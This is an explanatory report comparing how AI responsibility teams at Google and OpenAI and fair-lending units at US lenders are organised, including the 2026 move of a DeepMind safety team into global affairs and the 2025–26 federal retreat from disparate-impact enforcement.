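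The arrangement lasted less than two years. In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation and that Gennai had left the post of director. Google's *Building for our AI future* described wider changes that April. The company was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing in more AI testing.

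Google said the changes would create clearer responsibility at every level. That is plausible for testing, because a team can examine a model more easily if it works near the people who train it, but it is less obvious for ethical review. Trust and Safety staff usually deal with specific kinds of abuse, while Responsible Innovation could ask whether Google should build a product at all. People who moved may have kept asking that question, but Google has not published a comparison of reviewers' decisions before and after 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether the reorganisation made refusals less common.

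### An outside panel with no veto

Google also sought outside advice through the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, which brought together specialists in law, education, social justice and community work from universities and non-profit organisations. Its organisers and members, Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023), describe workshops on how to think about equity and vulnerability in AI. The panel advised on subjects such as generative AI and explaining models' decisions, and some of its work led to test questions meant to expose a model's faults.

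The panel had no veto, by design, which probably made it easier for product teams to show it unfinished work. Lawyers or teachers might also notice harms that engineers miss. On the job site, an education expert might ask whether the ranking treats a degree from a little-known college as a sign of low ability. The fairness team would not think to ask this if it compared only men and women.

Like other outside panels, the panel could speak freely but relied on employees to supply information and take its suggestions back to product teams. Smith-Loud and colleagues focus on what participants learned from one another. Their paper is good evidence that the panel widened the discussion, but it doesn't show what share of the panel's suggestions product teams adopted.

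### From DeepMind to global affairs

In August 2026 Google decided to move an "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing the internal email that announced the move (Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*). The newspaper had also seen discussions on internal message boards, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

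The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people interact with chatbots and how this affects them psychologically. Because this work concerns severe risks and users' wellbeing more than unequal treatment of groups, the team's experience may not apply directly to fairness teams. Like them, though, it needs information from developers who may not welcome its findings.

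In 2024 Google said it was moving Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. Two years later it moved a responsibility team of 90 people out of DeepMind. They may not have been the same people who arrived in 2024, since DeepMind already had its own safety staff, but the reason Google gave for the first move seems to apply to both groups.

#### What staff feared

Members of the team told managers that the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that they worried this would lead them to ask the wrong research questions. For example, a tester in another department can still ask a model a thousand questions about dangerous chemicals, but if the tester doesn't know that the developers have just taught it to order supplies online,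 those questions may all miss the new risk.

Some members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. This suggests that they valued being close to the developers enough to change jobs for it. They may also have cared about status, or wanted to remain researchers instead of joining a policy department.

Leaving DeepMind would make the team independent of the managers who build Gemini, but staff seem to have worried more about their new department, global affairs, whose job includes persuading governments to accept Google's position on AI rules. A finding that a chatbot harms some users could be awkward for colleagues who are telling legislators that existing safeguards are enough. None of the accounts describes global affairs suppressing a finding, but they all date from around the time of the announcement.

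#### What Google said

Google denied that the move would weaken its safety work. It said many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

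There is a reasonable case for the change. If three teams in different departments test chatbots for the same harm, they may duplicate work or each assume that another is doing it. A single executive could assign the work and present one set of findings to product leaders. Global affairs also learns early about new laws, and specialists at other companies found these to be the most effective argument for changing a product. The benefit depends on the combined team getting information from DeepMind as quickly as reviewers did when they worked inside it, and Google didn't explain in its statement how it would ensure that.

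The separation may have been only partial. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary in Daily News, says that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computers, and that the teams responsible for models' behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the laboratory. If so, the team could still run large tests, and DeepMind would still have safety staff beside its developers. But access to computers wouldn't by itself give the team a place in the meetings where developers decide what to build.

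DeepMind's leadership had changed three weeks earlier. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up daily control of the laboratory. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was leading the development of Gemini 4, took over and would report directly to Google's chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). If the responsibility team had stayed in DeepMind, the person in charge of the model it had to test would therefore also have run its laboratory, which is an obvious conflict of interest too.

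#### Since September

The detailed accounts of the transfer come from late August, before it was due to take effect, so they cover what staff expected and what Google promised. No public evidence shows whether the team has since lost access to developers, changed its research or had a finding overruled.

Another dispute at DeepMind suggests that such evidence is less likely to emerge. In November, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) that employees in London were frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say publicly about AI. The report isn't about the transferred team in particular, but if that team's members face similar limits, they may be unable to say publicly that the move caused problems or that their fears were unfounded.

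### OpenAI's different arrangement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also reorganised in July and August 2026, but it brought research and safety closer together by putting one executive over both. An executive with both jobs can order developers to fix a problem without first persuading a colleague of equal rank. But the same person also has to choose between a faster release and a longer test, with no separate head of safety to object.

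A report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team is disputed. That team assessed whether models could cause severe harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it too dealt with severe risks more than fairness. Even if the team was disbanded, its staff may still do the same tests elsewhere in the company. It would be useful to know who now runs the tests and whether a bad result can still delay a release.

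### Closeness and independence

A reviewing team has to find problems and then press for changes. Closeness to developers mainly helps with the first task, and independence from them with the second. Suppose a new model has 20 serious faults:

| Invented figures | Faults found | Share the team presses | Faults pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team inside the laboratory | 16 | 50% | 8 |
| Separate team, free to object | 10 | 90% | 9 |
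| Separate team, under pressure from its new department | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The separate team that is free to object does slightly better than the team in the laboratory, although it finds far fewer faults. The third team can no longer see the developers' work and has gained no freedom to object. Google's staff feared something like this result. Google in effect promised that better coordination would make up for any loss of contact.

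Moving a team away from developers makes it independent of them, but not of its new managers, who have their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits, winning over governments or protecting the company's reputation. The Ethical AI team was already separate from most of Google's product teams, but that did not protect it from managers in research. US lenders also separate the people who build models from those who check them, but under rules that a regulator can enforce.

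A company can also reduce the conflict without moving anyone. It could give a separate team the right to attend developers' meetings and see test results by a fixed date, or let a team inside the laboratory take a disagreement to the board without its manager's permission. If the job site gave its fairness team the ranking's logs every week and required a written reply to each finding, it would matter less which department the team belonged to. A change of reporting line does more damage when a team's access depends on friendships and informal conversations, because these may not survive the move.

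The evidence for keeping reviewing teams close to developers is stronger than the evidence for placing them in any one department. Staff who did the testing wanted to stay near developers, and Google gave the same reason for its 2024 move. The evidence on reviewers' independence consists of one serious dispute over a paper and fears about a transfer. Neither shows how often reviewers held back a finding because of who managed them.

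Google could answer much of this from its own records. It could compare the year before September 2026 with the year after on how many models the team tested before release, how long the team waited for access, how many serious findings it reported and how many of those led to a change. Model releases would differ between the two years, so Google would need to compare similar tests and note which findings other safety teams had already raised. It could do the same for the 2022 and 2024 moves if it kept the review files. On its own, a fall in the number of findings could mean either that the models were safer or that the team could no longer see their faults.

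## Fair-lending units at US lenders: compulsory testing, optional advice

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, starting long before most technology companies hired fairness specialists. Until recently, government examiners routinely inspected this work, which gave the lenders' specialists a kind of backing that Google's reviewing teams lacked, but executives could still reject the specialists' advice.

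*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first study to document fair-lending practice inside lenders. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers from dozens of organisations, conducted before a federal regulator rewrote one of the main rules in April 2026.

### What the law forbids and how examiners check

Two federal laws forbid discrimination by lenders. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of credit.

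Disparate treatment means making a decision on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender that used applicants' race as a model input would risk this. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that leaves one group worse off without a good enough business reason. Suppose a bank refuses all mortgages below $100,000, and this excludes far more Hispanic applicants than white ones because Hispanic applicants tend to buy cheaper homes. Under the traditional test, the bank must show that its minimum "meets a legitimate business need", perhaps because small mortgages cost more to process than they earn. It must show this even though it hasn't considered anyone's ethnicity, but it does not have to eliminate the gap.

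A rejected applicant would struggle to detect either kind of discrimination because she can't see the thousands of other decisions she would need for comparison. The federal agency that enforces US employment law relies almost entirely on complaints from people like her. Financial regulators can also conduct supervisory examinations, which are routine inspections of a lender's practices, whether or not they suspect anything. They can tell the lender to correct a weakness and start formal enforcement proceedings if it doesn't.

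Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a designated fair-lending unit. But the researchers had looked for people with experience of testing for discrimination, so their sample was unlikely to include a lender without such a unit. They also interviewed nobody from smaller institutions. A lender that expects regular examinations needs somebody to prepare for them, and most participants at covered lenders believed they had to test their models. Companies that sell credit scores but don't lend are not covered.

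### From a risk rating to a fairer model

A lender usually starts by rating each model's fair-lending risk. A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what interest rate, gets a high rating because it directly affects customers. One that forecasts how many people will phone the bank would presumably get a low rating and little testing.

Staff then review the model's inputs to prevent disparate treatment. They exclude protected characteristics and look for proxies, or inputs that stand in for those characteristics. For each input, they ask whether it has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan and measure how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator had seen lenders sort inputs into three lists. Modellers could not use inputs on the red list, had to investigate those on the yellow list, and could freely use those on the green list because they were clearly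 connected with creditworthiness.

The riskiest models also go through a test for disparate impact. The test requires data on applicants' race, which a lender generally has only if they applied for a mortgage and chose to disclose it. Many lenders therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Hispanic and half are white. If 0.3% of all Hispanic Americans live in her neighbourhood, but only 0.1% of white Americans do, the method puts the odds that she is Hispanic at three to one, or a 75% chance.

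Lenders widely adopted this method after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, indicated in a 2014 paper that they could use it. The CFPB's acceptance of the method also gave lenders a reason not to ask applicants about their race, even though asking would have produced better data.

With these estimates, a lender can calculate the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the group of concern ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

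Suppose a lender compares its current model with an alternative on a year's applications:

| Invented figures | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved, out of 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 5,900 (59%) |
| Hispanic applicants approved, out of 2,000 | 840 (42%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Borrowers expected to default | 342 (5.0%) | 359 (5.2%) |

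AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model scores a random borrower who repays above a random borrower who defaults, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The alternative model is slightly less accurate but much less unequal. It approves 160 more Hispanic applicants and 100 fewer white applicants, and 17 more borrowers default.

The lender in this example investigates any ratio below 0.80. Real lenders choose their own thresholds and also check whether a gap is statistically and practically significant. If only 20 Hispanic people had applied and the lender had approved eight, the ratio would be 0.67. Even if the model's true approval rate for the group was 60%, chance alone would produce eight or fewer approvals about 6% of the time. With 100,000 applicants in each group, a gap between approval rates of 60% and 59.5% would be statistically significant but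 too small to matter much.

Some lenders judge their models differently. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate. If 6% of white borrowers and 9% of Hispanic borrowers had defaulted, and the model predicted the same rates, the institution would consider the model's fair-lending risk low. The current model in the table could pass this test with its ratio of 0.70. Past default rates may reflect earlier unfairness, such as higher interest rates that made loans harder to repay.

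If a model fails its test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. The search matters because a lender can hardly argue that it needs its current model if another would meet the same need with less inequality. Most participants relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis. They removed one input, retrained the model, checked the ratio, put the input back and repeated this for each of the others, so a model with 40 inputs gives 40 alternatives.

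Drop-one analysis can work for a simple model, but in a complex one the remaining inputs may carry much of the same information as the dropped one. One engineer, who had also worked as a regulator, told Black and colleagues that the method no longer worked. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. The alternative in the table would qualify, since its AUC is 1% lower.

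Even a thorough search may not help every group. One engineer had to consider a two-by-seven matrix of demographic groups, and a change that helps one group can hurt another. For example, an alternative that raises the ratio for Hispanic applicants to 0.85 might lower it for Asian women.

### An executive can decline the fairer model

The lender does not have to use the alternative once it is found. An engineer described the fair-lending unit as a legal adviser whose advice the business could ignore. Company policy let an executive launch the original if they decided the alternative wasn't worth its cost and the business accepted the legal risk. Several other participants described the same arrangement.

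If each default costs the lender in the table $8,000, the 17 additional defaults would cost $136,000 a year, ignoring the interest from 60 additional loans. If the executive thinks that keeping the current model carries a 4% annual chance of a $5 million penalty, the expected cost is $200,000, so the alternative is cheaper and she follows the fair-lending unit's advice to switch. If she puts the chance at 1%, the expected cost is only $50,000, and she keeps the current model even though the unit has found the same gap.

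The fair-lending unit's role in choosing between models is therefore closer to compulsory consultation than to sign-off. Its advice carries more weight than a technology company's fairness metric because ignoring the advice may be illegal. But the law sets no minimum ratio like the one Meta had to meet for housing adverts, and a lawyer who worked in a fair-lending unit did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity.

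The business also decides, usually case by case, how much model performance it will give up to reduce inequality. Staff disagree about this, and one participant called the dispute "the source of half of my misery in life". Those who manage the risk of inaccurate models often want to give up almost nothing, while fair-lending staff will accept a small loss for a meaningful reduction in inequality.

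Some modellers would not accept any measurable loss in performance. Participants mentioned the KS statistic, another measure of how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. With a KS of 0.5, for example, the best cut-off might flag 70% of those who default and 20% of those who repay. Some modellers who had a model at 0.5 would reject alternatives at 0.4, 0.48 and 0.49 and insist on another 0.5. Others argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. If defaults in the invented example rose in proportion to the loss of AUC, a change that small would cause one more default about every 470 years.

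The same companies tolerated larger losses in predictive performance for other reasons. Models become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, and a lender may let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining. A participant asked why a loss too small to matter for the lender's financial safety became important when accepting it would reduce disparate impact. A 5% fall would take a model's KS from 0.5 to 0.475, so alternatives at 0.48 and 0.49 would both be within that limit.

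A modeller could reasonably point out that a model that starts at 0.48 will reach 0.475 sooner than one that starts at 0.5, so the lender will have to pay for retraining earlier. That is a reason to include the cost of earlier retraining in the comparison, but not to reject every alternative below 0.5.

Most participants blamed the disagreement partly on regulators, who had never said how much performance a lender should give up. Some wanted an official number, which would have ended many arguments, but lenders might then have treated it as the most they had to give up.

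#### Testing as paperwork

The lack of detailed rules had opposite effects at different lenders. One engineer's company searched a wide range of possible models until it had used up a set budget. Another engineer's team used generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one analysis. Regulators might have ruled out such experiments if they had prescribed a list of methods.

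Other companies did as little as possible. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. The lawyer also wasn't sure what the firm would change after a bad result. Examiners expected testing, and participants generally considered it compulsory, but companies did not always do it.

Fair-lending staff also spent much of their time explaining disparities instead of reducing them. If a lender wanted to launch a model with a disparate impact, it would often prepare a memo or slide deck for regulators that listed the model's inputs, performance and test results, and any fairer alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them. At least someone then has to write those reasons down, which the job site's product manager never has to do. But the staff may start looking for reasons an examiner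 will accept instead of a model that works better for borrowers.

Some justifications were easy to write. An engineer said, for example, that a lender could defend lower average credit scores among Black applicants by pointing to higher observed default rates. The former regulator had seen several companies refuse any loss of performance, citing their interest in profit. The regulator questioned whether this reason was sufficient, but accepted that companies were managing their risks.

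Black and colleagues don't report how often fairer models replaced the originals, although their interview guide included a question about this for engineers. Their study therefore can't show whether lenders accept more fairness advice than technology companies do.

### Why modellers may not see the test results

Many lenders keep data on applicants' race and sex from their modellers, who belong to the first line. The second line holds the data and runs the tests. Lenders worry that a modeller with access might build race into a model, deliberately or not, and expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

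At some lenders, modellers could not see the test results. An engineer told Black and colleagues that coworkers whose model failed would learn that they had to change it, but not how. If the model in the invented example had 40 inputs, its developers would have to guess which ones caused the ratio of 0.70, submit a new version and wait for another result.

The recommender-system engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues also lacked sensitive data, but they could at least read the fairness team's feedback. The lenders' arrangement protects the reviewers' independence but makes their advice much harder to act on.

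Participants thought this separation had worked reasonably well for small models that were easy to rebuild. With larger ones, modellers had to spend a lot of time explaining their work to the second line, and one participant said the lender practically needed two complete modelling teams. An engineer who wanted data scientists to consider fairness during development struggled to get the second line to talk at all, and left the company partly for that reason.

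The separation rests on a disputed view of the law. Many lenders thought that any use of race while developing a model risked disparate treatment, even if the purpose was to reduce inequality. Black and colleagues disagree, citing legal scholarship, but they don't argue the point in detail. In the invented example, if the lender lowered the passing score for Hispanic applicants, it would be treating people differently by ethnicity. The alternative model is a harder case because it applies one set of rules to everybody, but the lender would have chosen it partly for its effect on Hispanic applicants.

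Some lenders accepted this second approach. Their engineers trained many models without using race, measured the disparities afterwards and chose from among them. One engineer's legal and compliance colleagues approved of the method because it kept race separate from training. Many other lenders avoided methods that used demographic data more directly, even though most participants thought complex models needed newer techniques. One engineer found that fair-lending staff resisted improvements because proposing a better method implied that the current one was inadequate.

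A few lenders were changing who did the testing. In one arrangement, the first line built the best-performing model it could and only then tested it for disparate impact. Different people within the first line might do the two jobs. The arrangement kept building and testing separate without sending the model to another department.

One lender gave modellers an automatic bias estimator that provided basic information about disparities in a draft model without showing them any applicant's race. The lender limited how many times they could use it, because repeated tests can reveal information the tool is meant to hide. If a modeller adds an input for time spent at the current address and the estimated ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.74, she learns that the input puts one group at a disadvantage. After 150 such experiments, she might know fairly well which inputs could stand in for race.

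With a limit of five runs, a modeller could find a serious problem early and check a few solutions, but couldn't search through thousands of candidates. Early warning would still be more useful than an unexplained rejection of the finished model. Black and colleagues don't report whether models built with the estimator were fairer.

### What made lenders do the work

Participants said regulators' expectations, especially examinations, influenced their work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the company searched for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Examinations happened all the time, whereas a borrower had to suspect discrimination before suing.

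Staff also used other companies' troubles to win arguments. When a regulator announced a settlement with another lender, one fair-lending team would tell colleagues that they needed to raise their own standards. Ethics specialists at technology companies similarly took advantage of crises, but regulators announced settlements more regularly than those crises occurred.

Lenders also left out tests that examiners did not press for. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other groups too. Data on characteristics such as disability was also much harder to get. In insurance, one outside supplier saw little regular testing and thought companies would do it only if required to.

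Lawyers and compliance staff may notice examinations more than other influences because preparing for them is part of their job. Lenders that faced examinations differed from technology companies in many other ways, including the kinds of decisions they used models to make. But participants in different roles gave similar accounts and described how regulators affected specific choices, such as which groups to test and whether to document a search.

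Even with this pressure and a fair-lending unit that the law had helped to create, some specialists had to appeal to colleagues' consciences when they wanted more than records the company could defend. One lawyer would ask, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

### The federal retreat since 2025

The examinations that participants described have since changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. According to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), examiners will no longer ask for or review a bank's internal analysis of its disparate-impact risk. They still examine banks for disparate treatment.

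The CFPB also essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact before changing any formal rule. It did so in a memo, cited by Black and colleagues, that ruled out bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. In spring 2026, the bureau told Congress that it was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

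The CFPB then changed Regulation B, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the final rule of 22 April 2026, which removed the "effects test" for disparate impact and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the change a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement.

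Courts have the final decision on what an Act of Congress means, and Black and colleagues note that they have consistently found that this one does prohibit disparate impact. Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes the first, which two non-profit organisations brought with BLDS, a company that does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI, a software developer. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

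The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They argue that the bureau has abandoned a long-standing ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

The administration's main argument against disparate-impact liability is that it encourages the racial decisions it is meant to prevent. When the FTC announced in August 2026 that it would not pursue such claims, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said they pushed businesses to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. The lenders' experience partly supports this concern, since they had struggled for years to reduce disparities without considering race. But many were also so cautious that they hid test results from their own modellers.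 A ban limited to disparate treatment would also allow the current model in the invented example if nobody intended its ratio of 0.70.

Mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, according to the housing organisation NLIHC. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed to remove its regulations on how to assess these claims and leave the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). People could still sue under the proposal, but they would no longer have the department's guidance.

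Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, also forbid disparate impact in lending. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that the state is forcing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

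*Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, advises lenders to focus on disparate treatment and proxies but to continue disparate-impact analysis because of the Fair Housing Act and state laws. This makes sense for a large lender that offers mortgages in many states, but a company that makes only car loans, in a state without such a law, has much less reason to continue the analysis.

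The executive in the invented example might therefore decide that the annual chance of a $5 million penalty has fallen from 4% to 1%, and that the fairer model is no longer worth $136,000. She may also see less reason to test at all. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a company's legal risk, presumably because it leaves a record that the company knew about a problem. Federal examiners used to ask for that record, but it may now be more useful to a state attorney general or a borrower's lawyer.
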